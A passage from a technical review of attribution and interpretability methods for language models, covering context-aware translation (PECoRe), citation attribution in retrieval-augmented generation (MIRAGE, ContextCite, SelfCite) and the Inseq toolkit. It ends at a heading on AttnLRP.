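In other passages, the model's errors seem to come from its own earlier translation. mBART-50 turned a score of 26-00 into "26:00", apparently copying the format of the time 10:00 in the previous sentence. It also translated "reindeer" correctly without context, but wrote "renards" (foxes) when the context included a sentence in which it had already made that mistake. *From Insights to Impact* (Sarti, 2026), a summary of the doctoral thesis, lists occasional overreliance on the translated context among the weaknesses that PECoRe exposed.

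Warning translators about such errors could be useful. In one of the thesis's user studies, 42 professionals corrected machine translations, and highlighting likely errors reduced critical mistakes by 15–20%. However, the highlights came from human annotations and from methods that estimate translation quality, so the study doesn't show whether PECoRe's pairs would help too.

PECoRe is not limited to translation. The Inseq toolkit includes a general version, and MIRAGE adapts it to answers based on retrieved documents.

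### Why a method and an annotator might disagree

Suppose an annotator marks "chanson" (song) as the reason for a feminine pronoun, but the method gives the highest score to another word. Either the model did not use "chanson" or the method failed to detect its influence. The plausibility score falls by the same amount in both cases.

The annotation can also be too narrow. Sarti and colleagues give the example of "A report about the Impressionists", which a model has to continue with "has" or "have". The verb agrees with "report", but "A" is just as good a clue, because a singular noun has to follow it. If a model relied on "A" to choose the correct verb, a faithful explanation would look wrong because it wouldn't match the annotation.

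Agreement between a model's scores and human annotations is also ambiguous. In one SCAT+ example, an earlier French sentence already refers to the song as "elle", so the model could repeat that pronoun without identifying what it refers to. A high score for "chanson" would then match human intuition but misdescribe how the model chose the pronoun. If a translation is correct only with context, something in the context mattered, but not necessarily the word the annotator marked.

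*What Triggers my Model?* (Hackenbuchner, Tezcan and Daems, 2025) used contrastive attribution to study how translation models choose grammatical gender. It found a noticeable overlap between the source words with high attribution scores and the words that people associated with gender. The overlap suggests that models and people respond to similar cues, but here too, only if the scores are faithful.

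PECoRe's two stages need different kinds of evidence. The selection stage removes the context and measures the effect, so annotators aren't needed to confirm that a word's probability depended on the context. They can only judge whether that dependence makes sense. The attribution stage does need further evidence, ideally from altering the highest-scoring context words and checking whether the translation changes.

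### Large language models as translators

PECoRe's main experiments used dedicated translation models, but much recent work on context-aware translation prompts or fine-tunes large language models, as Appicharla, Gain and colleagues (2025) describe in *Beyond the Sentence*. These models can translate well overall and still handle pronouns badly. In *Context-Aware or Context-Insensitive?*, Mohammed and Niculae (2024) tested nine of them, with 7 to 13 billion parameters. Given five preceding sentences and their translations, the models produced the right German pronoun in only 26% to 36% of cases. A much smaller encoder-decoder trained on documents was right in 56% of cases.

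Mohammed and Niculae then replaced the noun that each pronoun referred to with one of a different gender. Accuracy fell by about 4 to 8 percentage points in German and 7 to 11 in French, so the models did make some use of the noun. They also used ALTI-Logit and erasure to measure the noun's share of the total attribution in five models. This share was lowest in EuroLLM-9B and TowerInstruct 7B, the two models that translated best overall. They concluded that such models need training that focuses on the relevant context.

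The intervention is better evidence for that conclusion than the attribution shares. The shares measure what led the model to predict a particular pronoun at all, not what led it to prefer that pronoun to one of another gender, so a noun could decide the gender while contributing little to the total. Shares also depend on what else is in the prompt. *Mind the Inclusivity Gap* (2025) attributed translations to the parts of a long prompt and had to leave out the source sentence, because its contribution was always the largest and hid differences among the other parts.

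In *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation*, Maka, Semerci and colleagues (2026) combined contrastive gradients with interventions in four language models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. They wanted to find attention heads that would help the model translate ambiguous words better if the heads attended more to a particular word, such as a cue in the context. Testing every head and connection would have taken too much compute, so they used gradients to rank the candidates and tested mainly the top 3%, forcing each head to put 99% of its attention on the chosen word.

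Contrasting the correct word with a wrong alternative was essential to the ranking. Average precision, which is 1 if all the helpful candidates come first, measures the ranking's quality. For EuroLLM 1.7B with five sentences of context, gradients based only on the correct word's probability scored 0.005. Subtracting the probability of the best wrong alternative raised this to 0.42, and using only the examples that the model got wrong raised it to 0.54.

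Many heads that already attended strongly to a relevant word had little effect on accuracy. One head in EuroLLM 1.7B attends from an ambiguous auxiliary verb to its cue in the context. When Maka and colleagues reduced this attention almost to zero, accuracy did not fall significantly. They suspect that other heads do the same job. An explanation based on that head's attention would closely match an annotator's choice of cue, yet the model could translate about as accurately without that attention. Forcing other heads to attend to relevant words improved accuracy, in one case by 3.6 percentage points on German pronouns, from 83.1%.

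That starting point is surprisingly high, because EuroLLM-9B, a larger model from the same family, scored only 51.4% when Mohammed and Niculae had it choose between correct and incorrect pronouns from the same collection. They used only examples in which the noun was in an earlier sentence, which may explain part of the gap, as may differences in prompts and model versions. But the gap is too large to treat either figure as a reliable estimate of how well language models use context in general.

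## Tracing answers to retrieved documents

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system searches a collection for documents relevant to a question, puts them in the prompt and has a language model write the answer. Many RAG systems also add citations so that readers can check each sentence. Choosing those citations is called answer attribution, and there are three main ways to do it:

- An entailment model, trained to judge whether one text follows from another, compares the finished answer with each document.
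- The model that writes the answer also writes the citations, because its prompt or its training tells it to. This is self-citation.
- An attribution method uses the answering model's probabilities or internal states to estimate which documents affected the answer.

Qi, Sarti and colleagues (2024) took the third approach in *Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. Their method, MIRAGE, adapts PECoRe from translation to RAG.

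### Support and cause

A document can support an answer without having caused it. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss et al., 2024) gives the example of a model that is asked for the capital of Germany and given a document containing the answer, Berlin. The model may have learned the answer in training and cited the document only because it matches. The citation is still correct, and the output is identical to that of a model that took the answer from the document.

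A document can cause a statement without supporting it, as when a model misreads the document and writes something false. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, point out that a method for identifying supporting sources might then return nothing, while a method for identifying causes would return the misread passage.

The better kind of citation depends on what it is for. A reader checking a fact needs a document that supports it, so the benchmark in *Citation Failure* (2025) requires models to cite supporting documents even for facts they learned in training. Someone investigating an error needs to know what caused it. Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful only if the document both supports the statement and causally affects it. This is stricter than the usual meaning of faithfulness, which would also cover citing a passage that the model misread.

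Testing whether a document caused an answer is harder than testing whether it supports the answer. Suppose the model gives "Berlin" a probability of 0.99 with the document and 0.98 without it. The small change shows that the model didn't need the document, but it may still have copied the name from it, even though it could have answered from its training. This is the same redundancy as in the game where either of two tokens is enough.

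### How MIRAGE chooses citations

MIRAGE needs access to the model's weights. It works in four steps:

1. Select the context-sensitive tokens of the answer as PECoRe does, by comparing the model's probabilities with and without the documents.
2. For each selected token y, find the token y′ that the model would have produced there without the documents. Score every document token cⱼ by the length of the gradient of p(y) − p(y′) with respect to its embedding.
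3. Keep the document tokens with the highest scores, using a cut-off of either the top three or the top 5%.
4. Replace each of these tokens with the number of its document. The sentence cites every document that appears.

In one of the paper's examples, the model writes "smaller" where it would have written "PC" without the documents. The gradient traces this change to the word "few" in document 1. If another token in the same sentence traces to documents 1 and 3, the sentence cites both documents.

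MIRAGE calculates both probabilities with the documents present, so the contrast in step 2 affects the scores, unlike in the simplest version of PECoRe. But the formula as written fails when the documents only make the model more confident in a word it would have chosen anyway. Then y and y′ are the same and every document token scores zero, so this case needs separate treatment.

Qi and colleagues set the threshold for context sensitivity in two ways. In the calibrated version, they choose the value that agrees best with human annotations on a separate set of examples. The uncalibrated version uses the same relative threshold as PECoRe, which needs no annotations but can also select tokens that hardly depended on the documents.

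With F for the cost of a forward pass and B for that of a backward pass, the total cost is

2F + (number of context-sensitive tokens) × B

An answer with 15 such tokens takes two forward passes and 15 backward passes. Qi and colleagues suggest replacing the gradients with rollout, value zeroing or ALTI-Logit, which need only forward passes. That might not be faster, since value zeroing took much longer than integrated gradients in the later test on Llama 3.1.

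### Results as of 2024

The first test used XOR-AttriQA, a set of short factual answers in Bengali, Finnish, Japanese, Russian and Telugu. Annotators had marked whether each document supported the answer. Qi and colleagues kept only the examples where they could make the original model reproduce its answer, which left 142 for calibration and 1,144 for testing. They compared MIRAGE with TRUE, an entailment model with 11 billion parameters.

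| Method | Average agreement with annotators |
|---|---|
| TRUE, original languages | 68.0% |
| TRUE, after translation into English | 84.2% |
| MIRAGE, uncalibrated, top 3 | 79.0% |
| MIRAGE, uncalibrated, top 5% | 83.4% |
| MIRAGE, calibrated, top 3 | 84.8% |
| MIRAGE, calibrated, top 5% | 86.7% |

TRUE was trained mainly on English, and its agreement on untranslated Bengali was only 33.8%. MIRAGE needs neither a second model nor translation, so matching TRUE is a good result, even though the calibrated version is only slightly ahead.

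The second test used ELI5, a set of questions from a Reddit forum that need answers several sentences long. Two 7-billion-parameter models, Zephyr and Llama 2 Chat, wrote answers with their own citations. Qi and colleagues then removed the citations and used MIRAGE to add new ones to the same text. Precision is the share of citations that are right, recall is the share of sentences with adequate support, and F1 combines the two.

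| Model | Citations from | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr | The model itself | 41.4 | 24.3 | 30.6 |
| Zephyr | MIRAGE, top 5% | 44.7 | 46.5 | 45.6 |
| Llama 2 | The model itself | 37.9 | 19.8 | 26.0 |
| Llama 2 | MIRAGE, top 5% | 26.2 | 29.1 | 27.6 |

Most of the improvement is in recall. In a preliminary analysis, Zephyr left 54.5% of its sentences without a citation and Llama 2 left 62.4%, and uncited sentences score zero. MIRAGE's citations for Llama 2's answers were less precise than Llama 2's own.

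ELI5 has no human annotations of citations, so Qi and colleagues scored them with TRUE, an entailment model. They criticise such models for relying on shallow cues such as shared words, and acknowledge that using one as the standard may make some of their results unreliable. Even a perfect entailment model would measure only whether a document supports the answer, not whether the language model used it. MIRAGE would lose points for correctly identifying a document that the model used but that didn't support the answer, and self-citation would gain points for adding a supporting document that the model hadn't used. The annotations in XOR-AttriQA also record support, so both tests measure plausibility, and neither shows that MIRAGE finds the documents that the model used.

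One of the paper's examples shows how easily support and cause can be confused. In an answer about library alarms, Zephyr generated the claim that entering the code on the keypad can prevent false alarms. According to document 3, entering a code into the keypad stops a siren that has already gone off. Zephyr and TRUE cited document 3, while MIRAGE cited nothing. Qi and colleagues count this as a success for MIRAGE because the document doesn't support the claim. But the wording is so similar that Zephyr may well have based the claim on document 3 and misstated it, in which case MIRAGE missed the cause. Removing document 3 and checking whether the sentence became less probable would help to settle this.

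### ContextCite and AT2

ContextCite estimates causes directly, by removing parts of the context. It deletes a random selection of sentences, records the probability p that the model gives to its original answer, and repeats this 32 to 256 times. It then fits a linear model to the results:

log(p / (1 − p)) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + ... + w_d v_d

Here vᵢ is 1 if sentence i is present and 0 if it is missing, and the weight wᵢ is the sentence's attribution score. The fitting procedure, LASSO, pushes most weights to zero. This works because an answer usually depends on only a few sentences. In one example, 32 runs were enough for a context of 98 sentences.

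Random removal handles redundancy better than removing one sentence at a time. Suppose the left side of the equation is 4 if either of two sentences is present and −2 if both are missing. Removing either sentence alone changes nothing, so both score zero. Under random removal, the average is 4 when the first sentence is present and 1 when it is missing, and the same holds for the second, so each gets a weight of about 3. But the weights are also about 3 if the value is 4 only when both sentences are present and −2 otherwise, so the two cases can't be told apart from these weights or from Shapley values.

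Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on question answering and summarisation, using Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini. They measured how much the answer's probability fell when they removed the highest-scoring sentences, and how well the scores predicted the effect of random removals. ContextCite with 32 runs generally matched or beat gradients, average attention and removing one sentence at a time. Average attention came close on Llama but did poorly on Phi. These tests are appropriate for predicting the effect of removals, but they favour methods fitted to removals, as ContextCite is.

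ContextCite can also help check answers. Cohen-Wang and colleagues gave Llama only the sentences that had most influenced its answer and asked whether the answer was correct. This predicted errors better than giving it the whole context. If the sentences that most influenced an answer don't support it, that can therefore be a sign that the answer is wrong.

ContextCite needs dozens of extra runs for every answer. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) introduced AT2, which does this work in advance. AT2 gives each attention head a coefficient and scores a source by summing the attention it receives from all heads, weighted by their coefficients. Training the coefficients to predict the effects of removing sources takes about 64,000 forward passes (2,000 examples with 32 removals each). After that, scoring a new answer takes less than half the time of one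 forward pass.

AT2 performed about as well as fitting a separate linear model to each answer using many removals, even on Phi-3.5-mini, where average attention again failed. Attention weights are evidently useful for estimating influence once a method has learned how much weight to give each head. A learned coefficient can reduce the contribution of a head that has little effect, but it cannot correct for differences between the value vectors of individual tokens.

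Other methods also try to reduce the computation needed. *Attributing Response to Context* (2025) removes each sentence once and measures how far the model's probabilities shift. It reports average accuracy gains of over 10% and up to three times the speed of ContextCite, though removing one sentence at a time can miss sentences whose information also appears elsewhere. *AttriBoT* (2024) speeds up the same kind of removal, partly by substituting a smaller model, and finds that smaller substitutes give less faithful attributions. The same problem could arise if MIRAGE is run on a smaller model than the one that wrote the answer, as Qi and colleagues suggest.

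### Models trained to cite

Zephyr and Llama 2 had no special training in citation, so they were weak opponents for MIRAGE. Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, trained a model to cite by rewarding it for citations that matter to its own output. Let r be a statement, C the whole context and E the cited sentences. The reward adds two quantities:

- Probability drop: log p(r | C) − log p(r | C without E). It is high if the statement needs the cited sentences.
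- Probability hold: log p(r | E) − log p(r | C). It is high if the cited sentences are enough on their own.

The term log p(r | C) cancels, leaving log p(r | E) − log p(r | C without E). If the statement has a probability of 0.4 given only the cited sentences and 0.1 given the rest of the context, the reward is ln 4 ≈ 1.39.

Chuang and colleagues compared several systems on LongBench-Cite, a benchmark of questions about long documents. They did not include MIRAGE.

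| System | Citation F1 |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, prompted to cite | 19.7 |
| GPT-4o, prompted to cite | 65.6 |
| ContextCite on Llama-3.1-8B, 32 runs | 64.3 |
| ContextCite on Llama-3.1-8B, 256 runs | 68.9 |
| LongCite-8B, trained on example citations | 73.8 |
| SelfCite, starting from LongCite-8B | 79.1 |
| Claude Citations, a commercial service, early 2025 | 81.3 |

ContextCite did far better than a Llama model citing sources without training to do so, but worse than models trained to cite. MIRAGE's advantage over self-citation would probably also shrink or disappear against such models, at least on this kind of measure. GPT-4o scored the citations by judging whether the cited text supports each statement, so the scores don't show that ContextCite is worse at finding the text the model used.

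SelfCite's results suggest that the sentences that cause an answer often also support it, since a reward based on removing sentences improved a score based on support. But the reward gives little guidance when a model can answer correctly without the documents. In the Berlin example, the answer's probability stays high whichever sentences remain, so every citation gets a reward close to zero.

Newer evaluations often use "faithfulness" to mean that a cited source supports a claim. *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (2026) uses it for whether a citation supports the claim before it. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) reports a best faithfulness score of 0.58 for a small research agent, which means that an entailment model found about 42% of the cited claims unsupported. *C²-Cite* (2026) uses citation F1, correctness and speed to evaluate a system trained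 to cite. None of these measures would detect a correct citation to a document that the model had not used.

### Whether models use what they cite

Wallat and colleagues tested whether citations just follow matching words. They took short statements from the answers of Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model trained for RAG, appended each statement to a different document, and ran the model again. When the new answer repeated the statement, the model cited the altered document in 12% of cases if the document was random, 57% if it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% if the model had already cited it for something else.

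The last figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often the model would have cited the document anyway. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) repeated the test with Qwen2.5-7B and added this control. For documents already cited elsewhere in the answer, the model cited the altered version 79–90% of the time. Without the planted words the figure was 100%, because the test selects documents that the model has already cited. The high rate is therefore not evidence that the planted words caused the citations. If Wallat and colleagues counted any citation of the document, the same applies to their 55%.

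The test is sounder for relevant documents that the model had not cited, because the control is zero for them. Inserting four words moved the citation in 9–15% of cases on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and in 3% on web text. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker and cited an article about Ledger. After Khan and Bhuyan added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited that summary instead.

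Khan and Bhuyan conclude that such citations are unfaithful, but they acknowledge another interpretation. The altered passage contains the words, so the model may have read them there, and the prompt allowed only one citation per sentence. The test shows that a few matching words can lead the model to cite a passage, but it doesn't measure which passage the answer depended on.

They also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same Qwen model, with rewards mainly for correct answers. None cited more faithfully than the original model, and one was 3 percentage points worse on web text. The experiment would probably have detected a change of about 7 points. However, the agents worked from fixed passages in the experiment, whereas in training they had run their own searches.

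*Cited but Unused* (2026) comes closer to measuring whether a model uses the retrieved passages. It changes the relevant fact in every passage that contains it and checks which version the model gives. A model that still gives the original version must be answering from memory, and no passage it cites supports that answer.

| Model | Claims from memory | Share of those with a citation | Claims from the passages | Share of those with a citation |
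|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 38 | 95% | 417 | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35 | 100% | 390 | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 56 | 89% | 224 | 93% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70 | 94% | 371 | 98% |

These models cited almost as often when they answered from memory as when they used the passages, so a citation is very weak evidence that a claim came from the passages. Still, most claims followed the altered passages, and only 8–20% came from memory. The test can't show what happens when memory and the passages agree, as they usually do for well-known facts.

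Measuring each document's influence separately would cover that situation, though redundancy would still be a problem. In *ProvenAI*, Faizan and Alharthi (2026) propose removing each document in turn to measure its influence, then checking whether the model cited it. They calculated citation scores for 7,405 questions but did not run the removals on the full set because of the computation required. In their worked example, one cited document had little influence while seven uncited ones changed the output. Their threshold is usually the median influence, so at least half of the documents count as influential by definition, which makes this mismatch less serious than it sounds.

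van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked for the cause of such mismatches inside Llama-3.1-8B. They used activation patching, which replaces an internal activation with one from another run. In their example, the document says that Kampala is the capital of Uganda, and the question asks for Uganda's capital. Patching the activation at "Uganda" in the question was enough to restore or break the citation, although the question's text was the same in both runs. The activation where the model produces the answer was not among the most important. This suggests that the model cites partly because a name in the question matches one in the document, through a process that is partly separate from finding the answer. Their main experiments used single-fact questions with one document, so they explain how the model decides whether to cite better than how it chooses between several documents.

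## Inseq and other attribution software

The PECoRe and MIRAGE experiments both used Inseq, an open-source Python library that Sarti, Feldhus and colleagues (2023) developed at Groningen with co-authors in Amsterdam and Berlin. Most earlier attribution software was for classifiers, which make one prediction per text, whereas a generative model makes a new prediction for each token it generates.

### Attributing a text instead of a label

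A classifier's decision can be explained with one list of scores, but a generated text requires a list for each generated token. Each list is longer than the last because a token can depend on the prompt and on everything the model has already written. A 100-token prompt and a 50-token answer give 6,225 scores.

The raw output is even larger because gradient methods return a number for every dimension of every embedding, and a tokeniser may split a word such as "Explanation" into "Expl" and "anation". The software has to merge these numbers into one score per token or word, which it can do in several ways.

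Researchers also have to choose which output quantity to explain, such as the token's probability, the difference between its probability and another token's, or the entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads probability over the vocabulary. Inseq accepts any of these, as well as user-written functions. The choice can change the scores. For example, a word that raises every candidate's logit by the same amount affects the chosen token's logit but not its probability.

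Inseq can also make the model produce a text that the researcher supplies, such as a translation other than the model's own. Sarti and colleagues caution that this works less well if the text is very different from what the model would generate.

### From loading a model to reading the matrix

Inseq's tutorial translates "Hello world, here's the Inseq library!" into French in three steps:

1. The function `load_model` loads a six-layer translation model and attaches an attribution method, in this case the plain gradient.
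2. The function `attribute` generates the translation, which has 12 tokens including the end marker. For each one, it calculates the gradient of the token's probability with respect to the 13 source tokens. Each embedding has 512 dimensions, so the result is 13 × 12 × 512 = 79,872 numbers.
3. The function `show` replaces each set of 512 numbers with the length of the vector they form. It then scales the 13 scores for each generated token so that they add up to 1, and displays a 13 × 12 matrix.

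Each column of the matrix holds the scores for one generated token, and each row corresponds to one input token. *Democratizing Advanced Attribution Analyses of Generative Language Models with the Inseq Toolkit* (Sarti, Feldhus and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a model continues "To innovate one should" with "think outside the box". The word "innovate" gets 0.70 of the score for "think", 0.45 for "outside", 0.20 for "the" and 0.15 for "box". The probability of each successive word rises from 0.50 to 0.82, 0.94 and 0.99. Apparently the prompt leads the model to begin the idiom, and the idiom's first words then make the rest almost certain.

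### Gender in translation

The first case study in the 2023 paper uses the Turkish pronoun "o", which can mean "he", "she" or "it". Sarti and colleagues put 49 occupations into the sentence "O bir ..." ("He/She is a ...") and had a model translate the resulting sentences into English. The translations used "she" for only five occupations and never used a neutral form.

They then compared the model's behaviour with US labour statistics. The probability of "he" minus that of "she" had a correlation of −0.44 (Kendall's τ) with the percentage of women in the occupation, so the model's preference for "he" tended to be weaker in occupations with more women. This is the clearest result in the study, although it doesn't use attribution.

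The attribution scores gave less consistent results. The first two columns below show how the scores for the chosen pronoun correlate with how far an occupation is from an even gender split. The last two show how the difference between the scores for "he" and "she" correlates with the percentage of women. Asterisks mark statistically significant results.

| Method | "o", chosen pronoun | Occupation, chosen pronoun | "o", difference | Occupation, difference |
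|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | −0.16 | 0.25* | 0.23* | 0.00 |
| Gradient times input | −0.11 | 0.22* | 0.22* | −0.01 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.08 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

Sarti and colleagues take the second column as evidence that the model relies more on the occupation when it is strongly stereotyped. The correlations are weak, though, and integrated gradients do not confirm them. It is also odd that the correlation moves to "o" in the difference columns, since "o" is the same in every sentence.

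The scaling may be partly responsible. For "O bir teknisyen" (technician), "he" is 0.46 more probable than "she". The occupation's share of the score is 0.184 lower for "he", while the shares of "o" and "bir" are 0.115 and 0.069 higher. Each column adds up to 1, so these changes have to cancel, and a higher share for "o" doesn't show that "o" had more effect.

A Dutch example shows why attribution should include the model's earlier output. A multilingual model translated "The teacher loses her job" with "zijn" (his). The English word "teacher" received only 0.03 of the attribution score for "zijn", while "leraar", the masculine noun the model had just written, received 0.13. When the translation instead used the gender-neutral noun "leerkracht" and the correct pronoun "haar" (her), the noun's share was 0.18 higher. Sarti and colleagues suspect a general bias towards masculine forms.

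### Facts in GPT-2

The second case study looks for the layers where GPT-2 recalls facts, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. Meng and colleagues had studied this in 2022 with a form of activation patching. They corrupted the embedding of the subject ("Eiffel Tower"), restored the original activations at one place at a time, and measured how much of the correct answer's probability this recovered. They found the expected effect near the output, and also an important site in earlier layers at the subject's last token.

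Sarti and colleagues replaced the patching with a contrastive gradient. For 1,000 statements, they took the difference between the probabilities of the right and wrong answers, differentiated it with respect to each layer's activations, and multiplied the result by the activations. Averaged over the statements, the results closely matched the earlier findings. The method needs one forward and one backward pass, whereas patching needs a separate run for each location tested. Inseq's *Locating Factual Knowledge in GPT-2* reports running the method on a graphics card with 6 GB of memory by storing the 1.5-billion-parameter model at 8-bit precision.

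Sarti and colleagues acknowledge that the gradient lacks the causal guarantees of patching. The match is also between averages over many facts, so the gradient could point to the wrong layer for a particular fact. It is probably best used to decide where to patch, since it takes little compute.

### The attribute-context command

Inseq's `attribute-context` command runs a general version of PECoRe. In the example reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of inseq*, GPT-2 continues "George was sick yesterday. His colleagues asked him to come" with "to the hospital. He said he was fine". The command compares the model's probabilities with and without the first sentence. Only "hospital" exceeds the KL divergence threshold of 0.428, with a value of 0.548, and the command traces it to "sick".

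By default, the command applies PECoRe's threshold of one standard deviation to both the output and the context. Inseq's source code also allows part of the model's own output, such as its written reasoning, to serve as the context, so a researcher can test which words of a final answer depended on the reasoning before it.

In the 2024 paper, Sarti and colleagues used the same procedure on a small chat model that answered a question from Wikipedia passages about Hawaii. The passages had little influence on the main answer, which suggested that the model had memorised it. The model still answered correctly when they asked again without the passages. This confirms that it could answer from memory, but not that it did so the first time.

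### Version, methods and models in late 2026

The current version in November 2026 was 0.7.1, according to Inseq's *Intepretability for Sequence Generation Models*. It supports most of the encoder-decoder and decoder models in Transformers, the standard library for open language models, and offers twelve attribution methods:

| Family | Methods |
|---|---|
| Gradients | Gradient; gradient times input; integrated gradients and two variants for text; DeepLIFT, which propagates differences from a baseline; GradientSHAP, which averages gradients over random points |
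| Internal states | Attention weights |
| Perturbation | Occlusion, which is Inseq's name for blank-out; value zeroing; LIME, which fits a simple model to the outputs for altered inputs; ReAGent, which swaps in plausible words from another language model |

In 2023, Sarti and colleagues planned to add value zeroing, rollout, attention flow, the vector-length scores, GlobEnc, ALTI-Logit and activation patching to Inseq. Of these, only value zeroing is on the 2026 list, so comparing the Amsterdam methods with one another still requires other code. Inseq's *v0.6.0* release notes incorrectly call value zeroing equivalent to attention knockout, though the two can rank tokens in opposite orders.

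Inseq's development continues, but slowly. piwheels' *inseq* dates version 0.6.0 to April 2024, 0.7.0 to February 2026 and 0.7.1 to March 2026. Gitpedia's *Inseq* records a repository update in May 2026. The documentation has described the maintainers as a small team of graduate students led by Sarti. Sarti has since finished the doctorate, so future support is uncertain.

Gaps between Inseq releases matter because the code it depends on keeps changing as new models come out. In version 0.6.0, value zeroing failed with the fast attention code that models like Gemma use by default, so users had to switch to slower code. Inseq's change log records a fix after that release, along with support for the first OLMo models. Because of software limits, *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) still had to leave OLMo out of its comparison with five Inseq methods and could not run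 ReAGent on Llama. It may have used newer OLMo models or an older version of Inseq.

*Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (2026) presents an interface that calculates scores with Inseq and has a second language model describe a heat map of the scores in words. The descriptions make the scores easier to read, but their fluency could also make unreliable scores more convincing. Sarti and colleagues advise against using Inseq's explanations in high-risk or user-facing settings.

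### How default settings affect results

By default, Inseq scores each token by the length of its attribution vector, which can rank two tokens in the opposite order from adding up the vector's entries. Suppose embeddings have two dimensions, and integrated gradients assign (3, −3) to one token and (1, 1) to another. The sums are 0 and 2, so only the second token contributed to the change in output. The lengths are 4.24 and 1.41, or 75% and 25% after scaling, so the first token ranks higher.

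Version 0.3.3 switched from sums to lengths in January 2023, partly because earlier research had found lengths more faithful for transformers. The drawback for integrated gradients is that the displayed scores no longer have signs or add up to the change in output.

The default for attention changed as well. Inseq 0.3.3 averaged the heads of the final layer, while the later tutorial averages all heads in all layers. In Abnar and Zuidema's experiment, raw attention's agreement with blank-out varied widely between layers. "Attention weights, calculated with Inseq" therefore does not fully describe a method.

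Integrated gradients also depend on the number of steps. Inseq passes users' settings to Captum, a general attribution library whose *Integrated Gradients* uses 50 steps by default. Inseq's own examples use 100, 300 or 500. For the Turkish study, Sarti and colleagues instead added steps until the scores summed to within 0.05 of the true change in output.

Using too few steps can give a badly wrong attribution. For an input of 2, the earlier function that rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat has a true attribution of 1. If each step uses the gradient at its far end, one step gives 0, three steps give 0.67 and fifteen give 0.93.

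*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) shows the same problem in a real experiment that applied integrated gradients to a model's internal components without using Inseq. Its main result is a difference in how similar two sets of attributions are. With one step, the difference was 0.06, which was too small to distinguish from zero. It was 0.31 with four steps and 0.26 with the seven used in the main analysis.

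*The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) is a good example of how to report such choices. It states the output explained, the baseline, the rule for placing the steps and the numerical precision. It also covers mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token through a few of many feed-forward networks. The router's selection may change as integrated gradients move from the baseline to the real input, so the paper tests both allowing it to change and holding the original selection fixed. Inseq's saved files already record the model, method and settings, so publishing them with a paper would provide much of this information.

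### What other tools can do

Sarti and colleagues note that Inseq has no built-in way to test whether its scores are faithful or plausible. The ferret library benchmarks explanations on both criteria, but in 2023 it did not support generative models. *Interpreto* (2025) supports them and includes tests that insert or delete tokens in order of their scores and track the output. It also lets users select a generated token and see its scores in the text, which is easier to read than a full matrix when the answer is long.

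Some methods need software other than Inseq. LXT's *Quickstart* explains how to run AttnLRP, which ranked the subject of the verb much better than ALTI-Logit on Llama. LXT implements AttnLRP as a modified version of gradient times input, so it needs only one backward pass per prediction. Captum offers fewer conveniences for generated text, but it works with any PyTorch model, including image and tabular models, and can explain any function a researcher builds around the model.

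Jumelet's diagNNose, developed in Amsterdam and released in 2020, provides generalised contextual decomposition. The library stores each vector together with its parts and uses Shapley values to divide the result of every operation among them. Researchers therefore don't have to derive new rules for each architecture, as they did with the original LSTM method. The library can also save a model's activations, train probes on them and run grammatical tests. A researcher can use it to check whether a vector contains the subject's number, whether the model predicts the right verb, and how much the subject contributed to that prediction. Of these three tasks, Inseq can only measure the subject's contribution, and it doesn't offer generalised contextual decomposition.

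Unlike these attribution libraries, TransformerLens and nnsight are designed mainly for changing a model's internal activations. TransformerLens converts many open models to a common format and lets researchers read or replace almost any intermediate result, down to a single attention head. nnsight works on the original PyTorch model, so it covers more architectures, and it can run experiments on large models hosted elsewhere. Researchers could use either one to follow up Inseq's GPT-2 study by replacing the activation at "Tower" in a high-scoring layer and checking whether the model still answers "Paris".

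## Tests of faithfulness and comparison with gradient methods

Inseq can run a dozen attribution methods on the same prediction, and they often disagree. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) compares four methods on a BERT sentiment classifier, using one sentence from a film review. The length of the gradient ranked the word "eastwood" highest in the sentence, gradient times input and LIME ranked it lowest, and integrated gradients put it in the middle. A developer who suspected that the classifier associated certain names with praise could cite these scores for or against the suspicion.

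Because nobody knows what the classifier did, researchers choose between the methods by comparing their scores with a stand-in for the right answer. According to Bastings and colleagues, these stand-ins include human judgements, gradients, internal representations, changes in predicted probability and simpler surrogate models, and they have led to conflicting recommendations.

### Gradients and blank-out as standards

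Abnar and Zuidema checked rollout and flow against both blank-out and gradients, and Modarressi and colleagues judged GlobEnc by its agreement with gradient times input. Mohebbi and colleagues later rejected gradients as a standard when they introduced value zeroing. Gradients have two problems as a standard: they go to zero where the output has levelled off, and there is no single gradient score to compare against. Bastings and colleagues count six versions of the plain gradient alone, because it can start from the logit or the probability and there are three ways to reduce each token's vector to a number. In the "eastwood" example, two gradient methods put the same word at opposite ends of the ranking, so no method could agree with both about that word.

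Blank-out has a better claim to faithfulness, since it measures an actual change in the output. It also gives the same scores to any two networks that compute the same function, however they are programmed. But its scores depend on the baseline. It also misses tokens that duplicate each other and counts joint effects more than once, as the two-token games showed.

If blank-out gives the right answer, the only reason to use another method is to save computation, which can be worthwhile for a long text. The other method then approximates blank-out, and even a perfect approximation would miss redundant tokens, as blank-out does.

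### AttnLRP

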